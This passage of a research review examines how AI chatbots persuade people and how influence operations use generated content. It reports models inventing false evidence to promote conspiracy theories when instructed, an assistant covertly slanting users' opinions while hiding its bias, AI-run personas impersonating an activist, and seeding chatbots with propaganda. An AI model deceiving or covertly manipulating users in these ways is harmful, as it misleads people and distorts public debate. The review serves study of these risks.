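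The method also works soon after a violent event, when few facts are available and rumours spread quickly. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited 472 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and 1,042 people who believed conspiracy theories about the September 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Both experiments took place within eleven days of the attack. Talking with a chatbot that questioned the theory lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of known facts. In the Trump case, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for it.

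Later effects were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. People who had talked with the debunking chatbot were less likely to suspect a cover-up of that incident. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment, about a mass shooting at a Michigan church, found no such difference.

A chatbot can argue the other side just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued either for it or against it. Changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows:

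| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when the researchers had told it to argue in favour, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three developers' models, which had permission to invent evidence, complied in most conversations. Between 41% and 89% of the claims they made in favour of the conspiracy theories were false.

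Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made almost no difference, because the released version would already promote conspiracy theories. Telling it to stay accurate cut the increase in belief by about two thirds and left its debunking as effective as before. The reduction came partly from refusals and partly from weaker arguments when the model complied. Some of the increase remained because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

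These beliefs were easy to reverse. The chatbot later corrected its false claims in another conversation with the participants it had misled. In the first experiment, their belief then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. People who encounter such a chatbot outside a laboratory may never see a correction.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation promoting it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points, and the rise was not clearly different from zero for any of the models. People seem more cautious about what they repeat in public than about what they privately find plausible. As with the petitions, changes in belief poorly predicted changes in behaviour.

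All participants began undecided, so the experiments do not show how far a chatbot could move a firm sceptic. The experiments also had no control group, although in earlier trials people who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic of conversation. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by quietly changing the instructions of a chatbot that people already use. A crude precedent occurred in May 2025, when xAI's Grok inserted political claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations.

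They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants used the assistant for at least four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups:

- **Stealth (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the assistant argued briefly against the user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
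- **Control (1,106 people):** the assistant had no such instruction.
- **Overt (632 people):** users had the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but not what it would be. They earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs, money and automation.

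The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and by the end 60% had seen at least one mention. Even so, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

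Of the 3,160 people, 2,566 answered the final survey. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the side the assistant argued, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. A single overt conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as an imaginary ballot. Stealth persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the overt conversation changed it by 21 points.

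The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% who never saw the topic. A rough estimate for those who did is:

0.034 SD ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD per exposed person

This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations that mentioned basic income, and so did not affect the opinions of the unexposed 40%. It also ignores any mentions in the other two groups. Velez and colleagues made the same kind of calculation with a stricter definition of exposure, which required the assistant to have argued its assigned side at least once. Only 44% of the stealth group had met that definition when the final survey opened. Among people who answered the survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of such exposure by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD.

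On either estimate, people who received the hidden argument moved less than a fifth as far as people who had the overt conversation. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of only about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.60) in the tenfold gap, while the weakness of the argument itself accounts for a factor of about 6.

Length is one likely reason for that weakness. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, against 212 in the overt chat. The time between the conversation and the survey may be another reason. The effect was 0.099 SD among people who had had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the survey, but these people used the assistant differently from the rest, so the comparison is not randomised. More exposure did not seem to increase the effect. Users whose earlier conversations suggested many openings received more than twice as many persuasive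 messages as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

Some users noticed the covert persuasion. The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased (by 0.12 SD) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that a company would lose customers if its assistant covertly persuaded them. But the stealth group did not send detectably fewer messages during the eight weeks, so the evidence for such a loss rests on what people said they would do.

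### When users raise the topic themselves

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people overtly to have much effect, and that regulators and customers would spot this more easily. One of their side experiments weakens that conclusion. In July 2026, before the main study, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a randomly chosen group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health. It gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one, about five times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion about basic income.

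The researchers regard this as similar to their overt test, because participants had a set task on a set topic. However, the assistant was instructed never to disclose which way it leaned, so its bias was hidden even though the topic was open. The main experiment is good evidence that slipping a brief argument into a conversation about something else achieves little, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a chatbot that slants its answers to questions people ask anyway.

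The researchers did not register the side experiment in advance, and they ensured that the conversations took place by paying participants. The effect also faded to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. A company could leave the slant in place and renew the effect whenever the topic came up, but this test was too short to show whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate.

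An AI's political influence depends a lot on how often people bring up politics with it. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. At that rate, a person who held ten conversations a week would touch on one of these subjects about every twelve days. In practice, these conversations are not spread evenly across users. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics to be the most politically engaged, who are usually the hardest to persuade.

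### Reach, effect and persistence

The effect on a whole population depends on three quantities:

average lasting shift = share of people reached × shift per person reached × share of the shift that lasts

Assume that one user in five asks a chatbot about a certain topic, and that a hidden slant moves each of them by 0.168 SD, as in the social media test. The average shift across all users is then 0.034 SD, the same as in the eight-week experiment. If 60% of that shift remains after three weeks, as it did in the social media test, the average falls to 0.02 SD.

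An outside campaign has to find its audience first. Chen and colleagues tested this by advertising on Meta's platforms and offering people $1 to talk with their chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 typed at least two statements, or 0.9%. In their first experiment, both the chatbot and the video had raised support for the fees policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. To estimate how a video would do outside a survey, where viewers may ignore it, they asked 12 experts. The median answer was that it would keep 14% of its survey effect, and the lowest was 1%. Those figures give the following estimates:

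| Route | Share of audience reached | Points left after five weeks, per person reached | Average over the whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks with the chatbot, as in a paid survey | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| People respond to an advertisement for the chatbot | 0.9% | 5 | 0.04 |
| Video advertisement, lowest expert estimate | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Video advertisement, median expert estimate | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

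A chatbot that is highly persuasive in a survey does no better in this calculation than a video that has lost 99% of its effect, because so few people choose to talk with the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues find chatbots cheaper, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter against $100 for video. That result depends heavily on using the lowest expert estimate for video while assuming that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey. With the median estimate, video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated how well the chatbot would do.

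In the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin argues that an ordinary message with a huge audience usually has more influence than a very persuasive one that few people see. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. So the operator of a popular chatbot is better placed to influence people than an outside campaigner, because it already has an audience. Velez and colleagues accept that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

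### Violence

These experiments measure opinions, hypothetical votes, signatures and small donations. None tests whether a chatbot can make a person more willing to commit violence. The closest is the study Costello and colleagues ran after Charlie Kirk's murder, which also asked about support for political violence. The debunking conversation did not change that support, which was already near the bottom of the scale in every group and could hardly have fallen. The conversation was also meant to correct a rumour, not to provoke anyone.

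*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) examines persuasion towards violence in chatbots, not people. After talking with another model playing an influencer, the chatbots expressed more support for violent protest and more willingness to go to war. A chatbot doesn't risk injury or prison by answering this way, so its replies are a poor guide to what a person would do.

In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed, which suggests that an inciting chatbot might mainly affect people who already share its view. That would fit the Dangerous Speech Project's view that inflammatory content needs a susceptible audience. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so the result may not hold for violence such as attacking a neighbour.

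The participants were also mostly paid adults in the United States and Britain, each talking alone with an AI. None of the experiments took place during an armed conflict or among people who had heard years of propaganda against a neighbouring group. Such research is difficult to do ethically. Costello and colleagues used mock posts to avoid having participants publish conspiracy theories, and a trial designed to make people more violent would meet far stronger objections. Evidence about violence must therefore come mainly from real events, where nobody has assigned the content at random.

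## What have covert influence campaigns gained from generated content?

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented users of generated propaganda are influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns to sway an audience, usually run by people who hide their identities. AI has made their writing cheaper, improved their translation and helped with their office work. There is much less evidence that it has brought them larger audiences, and hardly any that it has changed what those audiences believe.

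Much of the evidence comes from AI developers, who ban the accounts they connect to a campaign and then publish what the users did. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### What AI replaces

A campaign needs content, an audience, accounts or websites that look independent, and operators who choose the targets and messages. A language model can do the work of many writers and translators, invent biographies for fake accounts, and draft the operators' reports to their superiors. An audience is harder to supply. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI increases the volume of content and improves translation, but a campaign still has to put that content in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

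Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small case in Kenya, where one person used the company's model Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the posts look spontaneous. The user also advertised shops with the same template. Anthropic concluded that the political posts had circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform and had not reached the wider public.

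Investigators rate such results on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020. Category One content stays in one community on one platform. Category Three content has spread through several communities on several platforms, Category Four content has been picked up by mainstream media, and Category Five content has been amplified by celebrities or other prominent people. Category Six content prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence. The scale measures how far content spreads and gives little indication of whether anyone believed it. Anthropic put the Kenyan campaign in Category One.

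### China's "cyber special operations"

A large staff does not guarantee a covert campaign an audience. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts, emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user came back with a progress report to polish, which made it clear that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

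OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links this user to Chinese law enforcement. The user's reports described "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad, with 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of accounts, and more than 100 tactics. The user also reported that staff had tried Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. That may be why the refusal did not stop the campaign.

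The attack on Takaichi seems to have reached almost nobody. OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag named in the progress report and found it on several platforms. No YouTube video they found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. They probably missed some of the campaign, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

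The wider effort did little better by its own count. In one report to their superiors, officials recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The officials had little reason to understate their success, so this figure is more believable than most of their claims.

View counts are a poor measure of the harassment, though, because a campaign meant to frighten a few dozen people can succeed without a large audience. According to the user, operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian, and in another case posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their statements broke the law. The user claimed that some targets had posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but it found online traces that matched several of the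 claims, including the obituary.

### One batch of posts, two very different audiences

The same OpenAI report contains a rare comparison of posts from a single request. Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, used ChatGPT to write and translate content. In an operation OpenAI named "Fish Food", one user also generated short English comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar.

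On one occasion the user asked for seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI inferred that an account's popularity probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the post.

The numbers fit that explanation well. The top tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, but only about 3.6 times as many per follower:

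150,000 ÷ 600,000 = 0.25 views per follower

57 ÷ 827 ≈ 0.07 views per follower

The comparison shows that generated text can reach many people if someone with a large following posts it. But it was not an experiment. The tweets were worded differently, and some of the followers may have been fake. All six tweets were AI-generated, so the comparison cannot show whether human-written tweets would have drawn more or fewer views.

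Rybar's user also had plans for larger operations than posting tweets. One prompt concerned a proposal for an election interference team in Africa, and another outlined options for Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals.

### Getting into the news

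Campaigns have generally reached further when they got material into real news outlets than when they relied on fake accounts. In the Russian operation "No Bell", a ChatGPT user wrote articles about African politics, many of which appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin. He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no good evidence that he existed. The operation's Facebook pages did badly; the largest had about 3,000 followers. The operation "Trolling Stone" had a similar result in Argentina, where it defended an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested. Its Facebook posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions, but some of its articles appeared in regional news outlets.

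In an Iranian campaign, the same operators used ChatGPT for both articles and comments, which allows a closer comparison. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict under the names of seven fake journalists. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The comments got few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two.

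This is also the best evidence that AI can help with distribution. The operators used ChatGPT to refine their English and to write to editors. According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the AI had helped them produce text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. If clumsy English would otherwise have put the editors off, the better writing gained the campaign extra readers.

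The operation with the highest rating depended much less on AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, calls it "Dark Clark". Its Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America through an invented woman, Mia Clark. They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and Antoniuk notes that these employees seem to have written much of the material the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, but also to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

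By their own account, these operators posed as education officials in Lima in May 2026 and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Poles and Ukrainians. Stories about the instruction appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it has given. One person could have written the forged email without AI, so the operation succeeded because the operators chose a subject that was likely to cause offence.

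Another Russian campaign used academics' names and work to appear credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. The institute's index of national sovereignty presented Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. People in Israel may have represented the institute, but OpenAI did not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

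Campaigns that post comments have usually gained the least. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns, one against American tariffs and technology policy and the other against data centres. In the second, accounts posing as Americans complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They linked to genuine news stories, so the deception was largely about who was speaking. Neither campaign attracted much attention.

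| Campaign | Main use of AI | What it reached | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement on X | One |
| Iranian comments | Batches of comments | Few likes, views or replies | Two |
| Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low Three |
| Fish Food | Posts, comments and translation | Accounts with large followings | High Three |
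| Trolling Stone | Articles, translation and comments | Regional news sites in Argentina | Low Four |
| No Bell | Articles and social media posts | African news sites | Low Four |
| Iranian articles | Editing and pitches to editors | About a dozen outlets | Four |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports and some forgeries | Press in Peru and Poland | Five |

Access to an existing audience helps explain this ranking, while the amount of generated content does not. But the pattern is partly a result of how the scale is defined. A campaign reaches Category Four by getting into mainstream media, so an article on a small news site may rank above a Category Three tweet that has more readers.

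### What the developers' reports leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic can see how people use their models, but not how the same people use a rival's models or models on their own computers. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. The Chinese police unit probably did most of its AI work on models it ran itself. Operators who never use American chatbots may not appear in these reports at all, and the most careful operators are the most likely to avoid them.

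Much of the activity also looks ordinary, such as translating an article or tidying up a report, so a single request seldom gives an operator away. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges. Even so, the campaigns that investigators find may be unusually careless. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse.

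The operators' own claims are unreliable too. The staff behind Dark Clark took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and contractors have a motive to impress their clients. OpenAI therefore looks for matching posts and news stories, but it can only confirm that the content appeared, not that it changed anyone's mind. None of these reports compares people who saw the material with people who did not.

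OpenAI also has interests of its own. The Chinese campaigns in its June 2026 report criticised data centres, which the company needs, and an associated network falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI presents the campaigns as a threat to American technological leadership but acknowledges that they do not appear to have shifted public opinion. OpenAI may well be right about the accounts, but many Americans oppose data centres for reasons that have nothing to do with China.

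### Evidence that AI helps propagandists

Two academic studies find clearer benefits. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from real covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles making the same claims. They surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article on a claim, 24.4% agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who had read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the prompts or discarded weak drafts, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the originals.

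Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other outlets' stories. The models helped it more than double its output and cover a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found articles published after the change about as persuasive as earlier ones.

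These findings are compatible with the threat reports because they concern different steps between content and harm. Goldstein and colleagues measured how many of its readers a text persuades, and Wack and colleagues measured mainly how much a site can publish. The threat reports are mostly about reach, and neither study shows that AI increases it. DCWeekly is a single site, observed before and after it adopted AI, so something else may have contributed to its growth.

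The most likely gain is therefore lower costs. A campaign that already has an audience can give it more material with fewer writers, or material in more languages. The savings are worth much less to a campaign with no audience.

### Could swarms of AI agents fake public agreement?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect it to become easier for covert campaigns to reach an audience. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science*, they describe groups of AI agents that control many fake personas with little human supervision. Each persona would have a lasting identity and a memory of earlier conversations. The agents would work towards a common goal, vary their wording and adjust their approach to how people responded.

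The main danger they foresee is a false impression of agreement. People often judge what is normal or reasonable by what others seem to think. If dozens of apparently independent members of a local forum come to the same view over several months, a reader may take it for the view of the community. No single message has to be very persuasive or reach a large audience. Older networks of fake accounts tended to reveal themselves by posting the same text at the same time, which a swarm could avoid.

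This is a forecast, and the closest real cases match only parts of it. Anthropic found an operation aimed at Iranians that used a shared platform of AI agents with long-term memory, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonating accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people.

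The operation used memory, long-running personas and live conversation, as the predicted swarm would. But it also had a committee that approved content and managers who reviewed it. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two and could not tell how much genuine engagement its accounts had attracted.

A second operation in the same report had more accounts, but they were less sophisticated. Its operator, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and used Claude in hundreds of sessions with the same standing instructions. The campaign targeted the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and UN investigators who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan. On 4 June 2026 its accounts posted nearly identical graphics under one hashtag, a kind of repetition that a capable swarm would avoid. Anthropic rated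 the operation Category Three.

The components exist and operators already use some of them, but none of these cases shows a swarm changing what people thought their neighbours believed. That is only modestly reassuring, because a successful swarm would be hard to tell from a crowd of real people. A researcher could test the central claim on a closed forum by adding AI personas to randomly chosen discussions and then asking participants what they thought most members believed.

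### Feeding false claims to chatbots

A propagandist can also try to reach people indirectly, through AI models. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could fill the web with material that later ends up in models' training data. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim sooner, because it only has to find the page. Either way, the claim would reach people through a service they already use and may trust, so the propagandist would not have to build an audience.

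Researchers suspect the Pravda network of attempting this. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages and attract few human visitors. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's false stories.

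Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much less alarming results in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* Of the answers they collected from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of those references were in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They concluded that the chatbots were using poor sources where good ones were missing, and found little sign that the network had manipulated the models more generally.

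The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard started from false claims it already knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts presented the claim as true or asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Its result is therefore a better guide to how chatbots answer leading questions about these stories than to how often ordinary users encounter them. A repeated claim also doesn't prove that the seeding worked, since the same story may have appeared on Russian state media or social networks. Both audits tested chatbots that developers have since replaced, so neither gives a current error rate.

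## Do AI fakes mislead voters, or make them doubt what is real?

Candidates and parties can pay to reach voters, whereas covert campaigns often struggle to find an audience. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Some voters may believe a speech that a candidate never gave, and others may grow so used to fakes that they dismiss a genuine recording. Both have happened, but there is no good evidence that AI fakes have decided a national election. The main experiments on whether people dismiss genuine evidence were done before realistic AI video was common.

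### The 2024 forecasts and the later counts

Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It based the ranking on a survey of experts and gave AI-generated content as one reason. There had already been worrying cases. In September 2023, shortly before Slovakia's election, an audio clip circulated in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In the United States, a political consultant used a copy of President Biden's voice in robocalls discouraging people from voting.

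Counts of AI-generated content in the 2024 elections were lower than many people had feared. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections combined. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections, though Meta had an interest in a low figure.

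In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed a database compiled by the magazine *Wired* and found no intent to deceive in half the cases. Open uses of AI were common that year. Indian parties used it to recreate dead leaders addressing voters, and Prabowo Subianto's campaign in Indonesia used it to portray him as an adorable child.

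Counts of AI fakes depend on what they include. One South Korean count covered breaches of election law, whether or not they went viral, and reached 129 in about two weeks. A low total is only partly reassuring, because one well-timed fake could matter more than a hundred others. Some commentators blamed the Slovak clip for the defeat of Šimečka's party, but nobody knows how many voters believed it and changed their vote because of it.

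### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, counted AI advertisements throughout the 2026 campaign. Its staff followed news reports, searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, and looked for generated images and deepfakes. The table combines figures from the group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) with its later figures, reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

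| Period covered | AI advertisements found | Spending on them | Share with no AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 elections | Not given | Under $50,000 | Not given |
| 2026 campaign, to May | 33 | About $20 million | Not given |
| To early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |

The final figure of $187 million, which Deck credits to the journalism institute Poynter, is more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. That ratio is so large mainly because spending in 2024 was close to zero. All political advertising had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), which gives a rough share:

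$187 million ÷ $7,000 million ≈ 2.7%

The true share is probably higher, because staff cannot always tell when an advertisement contains AI material.

The September figures also show that advertisements without a disclaimer made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending. They averaged about $550,000, compared with about $350,000 for those with a disclaimer. The 69% may be an underestimate, since a disclaimer makes an advertisement much easier to find. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), Ridout and Franz, two of the project's directors, blame the lack of disclosure on a patchwork of state laws.

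An undisclosed use of AI is not always deceptive, though. Some campaigns used it for a shot of a handshake that would otherwise have come from a stock library. Three advertisements attacking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, show how much the content varied:

- His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed him writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.
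- The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm had a generated Talarico recite posts that the real one had written years earlier. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the fake Talarico adding "So true" after one of them. The video carried an "AI-generated" label.
- A group called Citizens for Sanity showed him in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things". It did not disclose the use of AI.

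The Paxton advertisement could mislead viewers about what Talarico had said. Few people would mistake the song for a real performance, even without a label. The second advertisement is harder to classify because it combined genuine posts with an invented scene and invented self-congratulation. A rule based only on whether an advertisement used AI would treat all three alike.

### Did the advertisements change votes?

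The published figures cover spending, which is weak evidence of any effect on votes. PolitiFact reported that the Citizens for Sanity advertisements had appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by late June, but one person may account for several appearances. An expert it interviewed said the actual impact "remains to be seen".

Earlier research on campaigning gives some reason to expect small effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American elections, and their best estimate of its effect on how people voted in general elections was zero. Those experiments mostly tested ordinary leaflets, calls and visits, so a convincing deepfake might have a larger effect. Travis Ridout told Rogelberg that false claims in an AI advertisement may influence even voters who recognise it as AI. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where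 your eyes lie to you* (2026), an expert similarly says that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings.

Election results can't show how AI fakes affect voters. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how a Republican candidate in Virginia debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him. Hashmi won, but the AI debate may have either reduced or increased her margin.

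A useful test would compare an AI attack advertisement with an ordinary one that cost the same. A campaign could show each version in randomly chosen areas and survey voters afterwards. Without such a comparison, it is hard to separate any effect of the AI from the effect of heavy spending on attacks.

### Propaganda that fools nobody

Some of the most widely watched AI-generated propaganda of 2026 was not meant to look real. During Iran's war with the United States and Israel that year, the Iranian group Explosive Media released cartoons in the style of Lego films. In one, toy versions of Donald Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, sit beside Satan before Trump launches a rocket at Iran. Cyabra, a company that analyses online manipulation, counted 145 million views of Lego-style videos in the first weeks of the war.

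As with the covert campaigns, much of the reach came from other people sharing the content with their own followers. Explosive Media's most popular Instagram post had about 260,000 views, while one repost on X by a Brazilian user with nearly 400,000 followers had 2.5 million. Platforms removed some of the accounts, but new ones soon appeared.

Nobody could mistake these cartoons for footage of the war, so viewers would have learned nothing from a label reading "AI-generated". But the cartoons may still have misled people about who was behind them. The group called itself an independent, student-led team, but one of its representatives told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer.

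The view counts do not show that the videos changed anyone's mind about the war. Some Americans used the images at protests against Trump, but they already opposed him. The cartoons probably did more to entertain and encourage sympathisers than to convert opponents, as in the petition experiments. Some American campaigns took the same approach. Axios describes cartoonish advertisements for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as closer to memes than to deepfakes.

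### Is misinformation limited by supply or by demand?

Sceptics think that AI makes little difference because false content was never scarce. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that most people see little misinformation, although the internet already holds far more of it than anyone could read. A small minority consume most of it, largely because it suits views they already hold. If demand limits consumption, most additional false articles will go unread.

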